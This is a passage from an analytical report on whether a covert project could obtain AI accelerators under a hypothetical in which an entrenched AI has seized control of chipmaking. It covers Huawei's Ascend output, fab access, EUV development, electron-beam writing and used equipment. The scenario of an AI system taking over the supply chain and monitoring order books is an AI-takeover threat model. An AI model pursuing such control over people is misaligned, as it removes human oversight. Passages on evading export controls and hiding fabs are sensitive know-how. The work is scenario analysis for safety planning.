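Huawei's output has nonetheless grown quickly. SemiAnalysis counted 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. Epoch AI's median forecast for 2026 is 1.5 million chips, or 880,000 H100e. That is less than 4% of the computing power Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce that year, but at that rate Huawei would make 10,000 H100e in about four days.

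These totals overstate what China could do alone. When engineers took apart a 910C, they found dies made by TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Epoch AI breaks down the 2026 output by memory source.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Memory other than HBM, possibly Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
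| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

If the memory for the 950PR is Chinese, about 990,000 of these chips need no foreign memory. Together they provide roughly 500,000 H100e, or 50 times the covert project's target. Epoch AI stresses that the exact mix is uncertain and acknowledges that its estimate of smuggled memory is speculative.

China's own HBM comes mainly from CXMT. SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT will raise its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 in 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. Using these estimates, Epoch AI thinks Huawei could produce around a million H100e in 2028 with Chinese HBM alone. That would be about 1% of Nvidia's output, so memory severely limits a country trying to keep up with Nvidia, though a project with a modest fixed target could work within that limit.

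### What Huawei's chips can do together

Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascend 910Cs in 16 racks and lets every chip communicate at full speed with any other. Each system provides about 290 H100e, so 34 of them would match 10,000 H100s. More generally, IFP argues that the speed of a single chip matters less when developers can join chips into clusters of whatever total performance they want.

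The method works less well as the system grows. Huawei's next design joins 8,192 chips but can't give every pair a full-speed connection, so congestion may delay data travelling between distant chips. Programmers then have to arrange the work so that most data moves between neighbouring chips. Huawei doesn't publish measurements that show how well this works.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated in November 2026, describes one data centre that runs these chips, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia. Contractors began clearing the land in October 2023, and the first building was operating by June 2025. Epoch AI estimates that by August 2026 the site held chips equivalent to 81,000 H100s in 8-bit speed, its computing equipment could draw 170 megawatts, and it had cost $6.4 billion. Reaching that speed would take more than 100,000 chips if all were 910Cs, and more if some are the slower 910B, as Epoch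 AI thinks.

From these numbers,

170 MW ÷ 81,000 ≈ 2.1 kW per H100e.

The equivalent figure for an H100 is about 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, which the Horinger figure excludes. At Horinger's rate, 10,000 H100e would need 21 megawatts for the computing equipment alone. Epoch AI partly inferred the number of chips from the power supply and the chips' known efficiency, so this is more a consistency check than a measurement. It still suggests that a 7 nm-class project would use moderately more electricity, with a smaller increase than the V100's 3.4-fold one.

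The study also shows how visible such a site is. Epoch AI's researchers followed the construction in satellite images and took the blurred colours of turning fans, water vapour above cooling towers and cars parked outside as signs that buildings were operating. Huawei had no need to hide these signs, but a covert project using chips made on older nodes would need more cooling than one using H100s, so it would be easier to spot.

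Satellite images can't show how well the chips train models, and the known evidence is discouraging. According to Epoch AI, when the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run and DeepSeek returned to Nvidia. Blablová and Rahman think developers can train on Chinese chips at extra cost when better ones are hard to get. DeepSeek hasn't given up on Huawei's chips. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* reports that it plans to use them at a one-gigawatt site.

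If Huawei needed years to write software for its own chips, a small secret team would struggle to write it for a new chip. AI models could shorten the work considerably, since writing and testing code is one of the things they do best. The software would also need to support only one model and one cluster, whereas Huawei has to satisfy many customers.

### Stacking old logic on memory

Some engineers hope to get around the limits of an older node by bonding memory directly onto the face of the processor. In an ordinary accelerator, data enters and leaves the processor through its edges. Doubling a die's length and width quadruples its area but only doubles its perimeter, so arithmetic capacity grows faster than the number of connections that feed it. With memory on the processor's face, the number of connections could grow with the area.

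This is why some people hope that even 14 nm logic, stacked on memory, could rival much newer chips. The case is strongest for generating text, where memory bandwidth is usually the bottleneck. A 14 nm processor with enough bandwidth could keep its arithmetic units busy while a newer chip waited for data. But stacking wouldn't add arithmetic units or reduce the energy each operation uses. For training, which depends mainly on arithmetic, a 14 nm die would still be several times slower than an H100's.

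Huawei is also trying to stack logic on logic, which does add arithmetic capacity, using a technique it calls LogicFolding. For its first phone chip made this way, due in 2026, Huawei reports 54% more transistors per unit of footprint and 41% lower power. By 2031 it aims to match the transistor density of a 1.4 nm node with 5 nm-class layers. These claims are Huawei's own, and it does not plan to use the technique in Ascend accelerators until 2030.

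Accelerators are much harder to stack than phone chips. A phone chip draws perhaps 10 watts, while an accelerator draws hundreds, and the heat from one layer has to escape through the other. Yield is also a problem because a two-layer chip works only if both dies do. In Epoch AI's example, where 70% of the phone dies work, about half of the two-layer phone chips would work, but only about 1% of two-layer chips with 800 mm² dies would. Manufacturers can avoid much of this loss by testing dies before bonding them, but this requires placing each die separately with extreme precision.

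The bonding machines come from a few companies, including EV Group and Besi, and US export controls don't restrict most of them. A covert project could not count on an entrenched AI to leave them unrestricted. Given how long Huawei is taking, a project would do better with flat chips and memory it can already buy.

### Who runs the older fabs

Only about half a dozen companies make processors commercially at 16 nm and finer. The main ones are TSMC, Samsung, Intel, GlobalFoundries and SMIC, with most of their capacity in Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and China. In 2019, fabs capable of these nodes had 8.5% of the world's chipmaking capacity, according to CSET. More companies, including Taiwan's UMC, make chips at 28 nm, with fabs also in Europe, Japan and Singapore.

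An adversary that controlled TSMC, Samsung and Intel, which run the leading-edge fabs, would also control their older production lines. That would leave few independent suppliers at 12 to 16 nm. One is GlobalFoundries, which has a fab in that range in New York State. At 7 nm, SMIC may be the only independent supplier.

SMIC would make a large difference in the easier and main cases. If it and Huawei stayed independent, the project could get finished accelerators with existing boards, links and software, without designing anything. An adversary would surely notice this gap, and could offer the Chinese companies better terms, threaten them, or refuse spare parts and servicing for the foreign machines in their fabs. In the main case, the adversary controls the companies that make the fabs' lithography machines, and a fab cut off from those companies would probably lose output year by year.

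Using GlobalFoundries or a 28 nm fab would be slower. The project would need a front company with a plausible product and a design team that could keep a secret. Design and first production would take about two years, or longer if the first version failed. But inspectors can check fairly well for hidden changes in chips made at 28 nm and coarser nodes, and the project would own the design files to compare the chips with. A 28 nm chip would need even more electricity than a V100 for the same work, so this route suits small clusters and finished models better than large training runs.

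In the harder case, the adversary runs the older fabs too. It can't simply close them, because cars, power grids and medical equipment depend on their chips, but it could check layouts and track dies there as it does at the leading edge. Sympathetic staff might still divert some wafers, and 2,700 wafers would be a small fraction of these fabs' output. But they would have to get an accelerator's masks made and its wafers processed under another product's name, which is much harder than stealing finished chips. Without its own fab, the project could expect little more than scattered, unpackaged dies made before the takeover.

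## Building fabrication from scratch

A covert project without access to an independent fab could try to build its own. It would need far less output than a commercial plant. Making 10,000 H100e of V100-class chips would take 2,700 wafers, or two or three a day over three years, and a large fab processes that daily number in about four minutes. But low output doesn't make the work much simpler, because every wafer has to go through the same steps on the same kinds of machine.

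### What a line needs besides a building

Chipmakers build a circuit in layers. For each layer, they deposit a thin film on the wafer, cover it with photoresist (a light-sensitive coating), print a pattern into the coating, and etch away the film that the pattern leaves exposed. Some layers also need ion implantation, in which a machine fires charged atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts. Chipmakers then clean, polish and inspect the wafer before starting the next layer. A 12 nm chip goes through this cycle roughly 60 times.

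| What the line needs | Purpose | Main suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | Print the patterns | ASML, Nikon, Canon |
| Deposition machines | Add thin films | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron |
| Etching machines | Remove material | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials |
| Ion implanters | Change how the silicon conducts | Applied Materials, Axcelis |
| Inspection machines | Find defects and measure layers | KLA, Applied Materials, Hitachi High-Tech |
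| Blank wafers | Provide very pure silicon | Shin-Etsu Chemical, Sumco |
| Photoresists | Record the patterns | JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu Chemical |
| Pure gases and chemicals | Supply the films, etching and cleaning | Linde, Air Liquide, Merck |
| Masks | Carry the patterns | Large chipmakers, Photronics, Dai Nippon Printing |
| Design software | Turn a design into a layout | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens |

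Small errors add up over so many steps. If a process has 500 steps, and each leaves a die intact with probability p, then

yield = p⁵⁰⁰.

About 61% of the dies work when p is 99.9%, but fewer than 1% work when p is 99%. Engineers reach 99.9% by adjusting each machine to suit the ones before and after it, and much of what they learn never gets into a manual. The AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* cites a 2021 CSET survey in which seven industry experts rated skilled people as the most important input that China lacked for making chip equipment.

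Lithography machines are harder to replace than other chipmaking tools. According to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026), China has strong sales of etching and deposition machines but produces only five lithography machines a year, while ASML produces 130.

### How an EUV machine works

The narrowest evenly spaced lines that a lithography machine can print in one exposure are roughly

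line width ≈ k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture.

The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the optics can focus. The factor k depends on the process and can't go below 0.25. The best DUV machines use 193 nm light and immersion, which means putting water between the lens and the wafer to raise the aperture to 1.35. With k at 0.28, they print lines about 40 nm wide. An EUV machine with 13.5 nm light, an aperture of 0.33 and k at 0.32 prints lines about 13 nm wide.

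To make EUV light, the machine fires a laser at droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second and turns them into plasma at 200,000 °C, according to Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025). A curved mirror collects the light that the plasma gives off. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so it has to travel through a near-vacuum and bounce off mirrors. Even the mask is a mirror. Each one reflects at most about 70% of the light, so after 11 reflections the share left is

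0.7¹¹ ≈ 2%.

The source therefore has to be very powerful for the machine to expose wafers quickly. The machine also has to keep tin off its mirrors, which is one purpose of the low-pressure hydrogen gas inside it.

The German company Trumpf makes the laser in ASML's EUV machines. Cymer, an American company that ASML bought in 2013, developed the rest of the light source. The mirrors take months to make. They come from a Carl Zeiss subsidiary that is 24.9% owned by ASML and sells its EUV optics only to ASML. The AI Futures Project counts more than 100,000 components in each machine and 5,100 suppliers to ASML. ASML's contracts forbid its core suppliers to sell EUV components to anyone else.

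ASML built its first working EUV prototype in 2001 and told Reuters that it then took nearly two decades and billions of euros to produce commercial chips, in 2019. The light source alone delayed it for years. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* puts the source power at about 10 watts in ASML's 2007 demonstration machines and at most 11 watts in the Cymer sources that exposed wafers in 2012. Cymer showed about 40 watts in 2013. Later machines started at 125 to 150 watts, still too little for mass production.

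Nikon and Canon had money and had long dominated the lithography business, but neither brought an EUV machine to market. The Korea Herald's *Why China's EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade* adds that a working machine is useless without suitable masks, photoresists and pellicles, the thin films that keep dust off a mask.

### China's secret EUV programme

The closest real example of building such a machine in secret is an EUV prototype in Shenzhen, which a team of former ASML engineers completed in early 2025, according to Reuters. It fills nearly an entire factory floor, whereas ASML's most advanced machine is about the size of a school bus. By December 2025 it was generating EUV light but had not made a working chip. The Chinese government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

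TrendForce (2026) reported in September 2026 that the prototype had still not produced a working chip. A month later, senior Huawei executive Richard Yu confirmed that China was developing EUV machines but did not say when one would be ready, according to iXBT's *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026).

The prototype's developers worked in secret. One recruit received an identity card in a false name and then met former ASML colleagues who were using false names too. Huawei, which coordinates thousands of engineers in companies and institutes across the country, keeps its teams apart so that few people know the whole plan. Staff in its semiconductor teams often sleep at work during the week. These measures kept the prototype out of the press until several people talked to Reuters, although foreign intelligence services may have known about it earlier. A covert project could copy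 the false names and separate teams, but it wouldn't have the protection of a state that runs the police and wants the project to succeed.

The programme also depended on parts and people from ASML's supply chain. Reuters' sources said that reverse-engineering the machines would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans. China offered foreign-based chip experts signing bonuses that started at $420,000 to $700,000 and help buying a home. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble components from EUV and DUV machines. A camera films each desk, and the graduates earn bonuses for successful reassemblies. The programme gets parts from old ASML machines and second-hand markets, sometimes through chains of companies that hide the buyer. It has still struggled to match Zeiss's mirrors.

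A second Chinese effort is much more public. In 2026 the startup Langdao Silex exhibited a light source that it says produces more than 15 watts. This is plausible on paper, since a 1,000-watt laser with the claimed conversion efficiency of 2% would give

1,000 W × 0.02 = 20 W.

But the company seems to measure the light at the plasma, before any is lost at the mirrors, and it did not switch the source on at the exhibition. 聯合新聞網's *陸產EUV光源樣機現身了 朗道燧岩展出高端曝光機心臟* reports that 90% of the parts are Chinese. The rest are mainly key components that the company has trouble importing, and Chinese substitutes are less stable. Staff expected even this low-power source to take three to five years to reach mass production.

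Jo (2026) reports in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* that Korean experts doubt China can build a viable EUV machine within ten years. One, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, thinks China may publicise prototypes partly to persuade the United States and its allies that export controls are pointless. Another points out that state-funded researchers need to show results.

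### How long catching up might take

The AI Futures Project used ASML's history to forecast China's progress in two ways. The first takes the year China started and adds the time the global industry needed. EUV took 23 years, from the founding of an American research consortium in 1997 to TSMC's 5 nm production in 2020. That gives 2038 if China's serious effort began in 2015, or 2044 if it began in 2021. The second finds the old ASML machine that most resembles China's best one today and adds the years ASML took from there. It compares the Shenzhen prototype with ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 or 2008.

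| Machine in large-scale commercial use | Counting from the start of China's effort | Counting from China's best machine in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV, good enough for 7 nm | 2032–2038 | 2033–2036 |
| EUV, good enough for 5 nm | 2038–2044 | 2037–2039 |

These are starting points for a forecast, and they rest on the history of one company. China could be faster because it knows which approach worked. For example, it can skip xenon, which ASML tried before settling on tin. China also has a $48 billion state fund whose targets include lithography. But its suppliers have far less experience, and Chinese companies make less than 1% of the photoresist that the country uses even for common types of DUV machine.

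A covert project could accept slower machines, more frequent breakdowns and lower yields than large-scale commercial use would allow, so long as it finished a few thousand wafers. The Shenzhen programme's target of working chips by 2028 or 2030 is closer to what the project would need. Even with a large country's resources, China would reach that target at least nine years after it began the effort.

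### China's DUV machines

The project would probably not need EUV, since immersion DUV machines can make 7 nm chips by multipatterning. China has made more progress on immersion machines than on EUV. TrendForce (2026) cites a Financial Times report that SMIC has been testing an immersion machine from Yuliangsheng, a state-backed startup, since September 2025. The machine prints 28 nm-class features in one exposure.

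Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company that has absorbed teams from Yuliangsheng and from SMEE, China's oldest lithography company, began producing immersion DUV lithography machines in 2026. The Standard's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (2026) reports plans for about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reports that Aishengna had delivered the first five by the end of July. The machines still need testing, and a source told Reuters that they remain far from matching ASML's.

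Testing takes a long time because a lithography machine improves only when a fab runs real wafers through it. SMEE was founded in 2002 but has sold hardly any of its 90 nm machines. According to the AI Futures Project, a Chinese semiconductor executive said in 2023 that no chipmaker had dared to switch on a domestic machine in its fab. Export controls have since given SMIC and others a reason to try domestic machines.

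Aishengna also shows that a large effort can reveal little about itself. It has registered capital of 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion) but no website. It could still hire from existing companies and deliver its machines to working fabs, whereas a covert project would have to build the machine and the fab together. If a wafer came out wrong, its staff might not be able to tell whether the machine or the fab had caused the defect.

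### Rapidus and the Soviet Union

Japan's Rapidus is a test of how fast a newcomer can start making advanced chips when it can buy the best equipment. Eight large Japanese companies founded it in 2022 to make 2 nm chips. IBM licensed its process to Rapidus and trained more than 100 of its engineers in New York State. Construction of the fab began in Hokkaido in September 2023, the first EUV machine arrived in December 2024, and Rapidus announced working transistors in July 2025. By then the government had committed about 1.7 trillion yen ($12 billion), and Rapidus expected to need about 5 trillion yen in total before mass production, which it planned for 2027.

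A new company with a licensed process, new machines and suppliers who wanted it to succeed took three years to make its first transistors and allowed two more to turn them into products. A covert project would have none of these advantages. It could greatly reduce costs by aiming for a much older process and a far smaller output, but five years is probably still optimistic because it would have to find its machines second-hand.

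The Soviet Union had to build its chip industry without willing suppliers. In the 1960s it developed Zelenograd, a town outside Moscow, into a centre for microelectronics, and its leaders decided to copy American chips. Soviet engineers dissolved the layers of a chip one by one, photographed each and redrew the circuit. By the end of the 1970s, Soviet factories were making a copy of the 8080, a processor Intel had released in 1974. Soviet agents and front companies also obtained a great deal of Western chipmaking equipment despite export controls.

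The Soviet Union had its own ministry of electronics, an intelligence service and a military that bought chips whatever they cost, but copying never let it catch up with American companies, which had usually moved on by the time a copy was ready. That lag would matter less to a covert project, which could be satisfied with a chip from 2017. The Soviet industry's everyday problems with supplies and maintenance would matter more. Factories often lacked sufficiently pure chemicals and silicon, and smuggled machines came without spare parts or anyone to service them. Copying has also become much harder. Engineers could trace the 8080's roughly 5,000 transistors by eye, but a V100 has 21.1 billion.

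### Writing circuits with an electron beam

A project could avoid lithography machines altogether by drawing each pattern with a beam of electrons. Research laboratories do this routinely and can write lines narrower than 10 nm, finer than an EUV machine prints in one exposure. The beam also needs no mask. But it draws the pattern point by point, and every point needs enough electrons to change the resist:

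time = dose × area ÷ current.

A typical dose is 100 microcoulombs per square centimetre. If the pattern covers half of a 300 mm wafer, the area is about 350 cm², and a strong beam carries 100 nanoamperes. Then

time = (100 × 10⁻⁶ C/cm² × 350 cm²) ÷ (100 × 10⁻⁹ A) = 350,000 s,

or about four days for one layer of one wafer. An EUV machine exposes more than 200 wafers an hour, which is 18 seconds for each. Matching it would take

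350,000 ÷ 18 ≈ 19,000 beams,

with a combined current of 1.9 milliamperes.

Machines with more beams than that already exist. The Austrian company IMS Nanofabrication sells one with 262,144 beams, which chipmakers use to write masks. But its total current is only about one microampere, nearly 2,000 times less than needed, so it would take almost ten hours per layer. Raising the current would blur the pattern, because electrons repel one another more in a denser stream. The Dutch company Mapper tried for years to build a multi-beam machine for wafers. It went bankrupt in 2018, and ASML bought its technology.

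The project needs far fewer wafers than a commercial fab, so these low speeds are less of a problem. At 60 exposures per wafer, its 2,700 wafers need 162,000 exposures. The table shows how many machines, running constantly, would finish them in three years.

| Method | Time per exposure | Machines for all 60 layers | Machines for the 10 finest layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single electron beam (100 nA) | 4 days | 600 | 100 |
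| Multi-beam machine (1 µA) | 10 hours | 60 | 10 |
| Used DUV machine, 100 wafers an hour | 36 seconds | 1, in about 10 weeks | 1, in under 2 weeks |

Buying a hundred electron-beam writers would be very conspicuous, since even a large university owns only a few, and a single old DUV machine would help the project more than all of them. These estimates also leave out the time needed to move and align the wafer.

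An electron beam is much more practical for writing masks. Lithography machines usually shrink the pattern by a factor of four, so a mask for an 815 mm² die has a pattern with 16 times the die's area. If the beam writes half of that area, one mask takes about 18 hours and a set of 60 takes about six weeks. Real masks would take longer, because they need extra detail and some will have faults. But by writing its own masks, the project could keep its design from commercial mask makers, who might recognise it as an accelerator.

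### Stamps, X-rays and very small fabs

Nanoimprint presses a patterned stamp into soft resist, which then hardens. Canon began selling a nanoimprint machine for chipmaking in 2023 and says the machine can print lines 14 nm wide. A project could write the stamps itself. Writing a stamp for one die, at the same scale as the printed pattern, would take a 100-nanoampere electron beam little more than an hour per layer, though stamps this fine need slower and more careful writing. Printing with the stamp is the difficult part, because a speck of dust can damage the stamp, which then repeats the flaw on every die, and each layer must line up with the last to within a few nanometres. Only Canon makes a commercial machine of this kind for advanced chips, so an adversary would have few sales to monitor.

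X-rays have a shorter wavelength than EUV light. Substrate, an American startup, announced in 2025 that its X-ray machine had printed features 12 nm wide, but it had not shown a working chip. The AI Futures Project treats Substrate's approach as more speculative than that of xLight, another American company that wants to supply ASML's machines with EUV light from a particle accelerator. Researchers at Tsinghua University are working on a different accelerator-based source and have reportedly received money for a test site. All three approaches depend on new and unusual equipment, and a large accelerator would be hard to hide.

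Japan's "minimal fab", led by a national research institute, makes the fab itself smaller. It uses wafers half an inch across and machines about 30 cm wide. Sealed containers carry the wafers between machines, so the line needs no clean room. The line would be easy to hide in an ordinary building, but its exposure machine cannot print features smaller than about half a micrometre. A V100-size die measures almost 3 cm on each side, so it would not fit on the wafer.

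At the smallest scale, Sam Zeloof, an American student, made a chip in his parents' garage in 2021 with mostly second-hand equipment. It had 100 transistors with gates 10 micrometres long, about the size Intel used in its first processor in 1971. His approach doesn't help make an accelerator, which needs billions of transistors and features hundreds of times finer.

| Method | Smallest features shown | Main obstacle for a covert project |
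|---|---|---|
| Single electron beam | Under 10 nm | Days per layer for each wafer |
| Canon's nanoimprint | 14 nm, according to Canon | Defects, alignment and a single supplier |
| Substrate's X-ray machine | 12 nm, according to Substrate | No working chip shown in 2025 |
| Minimal fab | About 500 nm | Coarse features and tiny wafers |
| Garage chip | 10,000 nm | Far too few transistors |

### Used and diverted machines

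If one old immersion machine could print everything the project needs, the obvious approach is to find one. Reuters' sources said that international banks regularly auction older chipmaking equipment, and a Chinese auction site listed old ASML machines as recently as October 2025. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* points out that China's 7 nm chips came from DUV machines that its companies had bought from ASML before restrictions took effect. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024.

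Buyers have also found ways around the rules while machines were still on sale. The House Select Committee on the CCP reported in *Selling the Forges of the Future* that some Chinese companies stood in for restricted ones and could receive American equipment until the United States restricted them too, potentially as late as December 2024. The committee also found that Chinese companies were rapidly buying advanced DUV machines that the rules barred only particular fabs from receiving.

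Manufacturers can break export rules themselves. In February 2026, Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million to settle US charges that it had shipped ion implanters to SMIC without the required licences. The machines, worth about $126 million, went through the company's South Korean subsidiary in 2021 and 2022. The penalty came more than three years after the shipments ended.

This evidence applies best to the easier case, in which people still sell lithography machines and everything else a fab needs. In the main case, the adversary has ASML's sales and service records and could ask to see every immersion machine on the list. There are far fewer of these machines than accelerators, and each is the size of a room. If a fab claimed to have scrapped one, an inspector might ask to see the lens as proof. The adversary would not automatically control the companies that make etching, deposition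 and implantation machines, so those machines might be easier to buy, at least until it noticed the gap.

A used machine also needs maintenance because its laser and optics wear out, and the manufacturer's engineers normally do that work. The project would need a second machine for parts and at least a few people who had serviced that model before. Chinese fabs have operated for years under partial restrictions, but they still have many foreign machines and large teams who know them.

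### Could anyone hide a fab?

Koopmanschap and Barten expect covert fabs to become feasible only as dangerous AI comes to need fewer chips. They suggest tracking chipmaking equipment as well as chips, which would make a covert fab harder to equip. An older essay, *Slowing Moore's Law*, argues that fabs are so expensive and concentrated that governments could slow progress in computing by regulating or attacking them. It describes fabs as vulnerable to states but not to small groups such as terrorists. If the essay is right, an entrenched AI with at least the reach of a state could probably also stop a new fab once it knew the fab's location.

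Even a fab that makes only three wafers a day needs at least one of each machine, along with pure water, toxic gases and waste treatment. It would have dozens of machines rather than the hundreds or thousands in a commercial fab, so the building could be much smaller, but it would require almost as many kinds of suspicious purchases. The closest existing model is a research line such as the one at imec, a Belgian institute that develops new processes for the chip industry. Taking over part of such a line would be much easier than building one in secret, because it already has staff and a plausible reason to order anything. However, research lines would be among the first places an adversary would inspect.

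Capable AI might shorten the work. The AI Futures Project expects AI to help China write the millions of lines of code in an EUV machine, and later to replace some physical experiments with better simulations. Automated laboratories could run more experiments, and automated researchers could learn more from each. The forecasters do not estimate the effect and expect physical tests to remain a bottleneck for much of the research. If tests take up half of a ten-year effort and AI does everything else ten times as fast, the effort still takes

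10 × (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 10) = 5.5 years.

AI could help a small team most by supplying knowledge that now takes hundreds of specialists, such as how to diagnose why a batch of wafers failed. Nobody has shown a model doing this for a whole process without experienced engineers. The team would also need a capable model, and chips to run it, before making any chips of its own. The adversary would have better models and could use them to read the order books of every company that sells photoresist or arsine, a toxic gas used in implantation.
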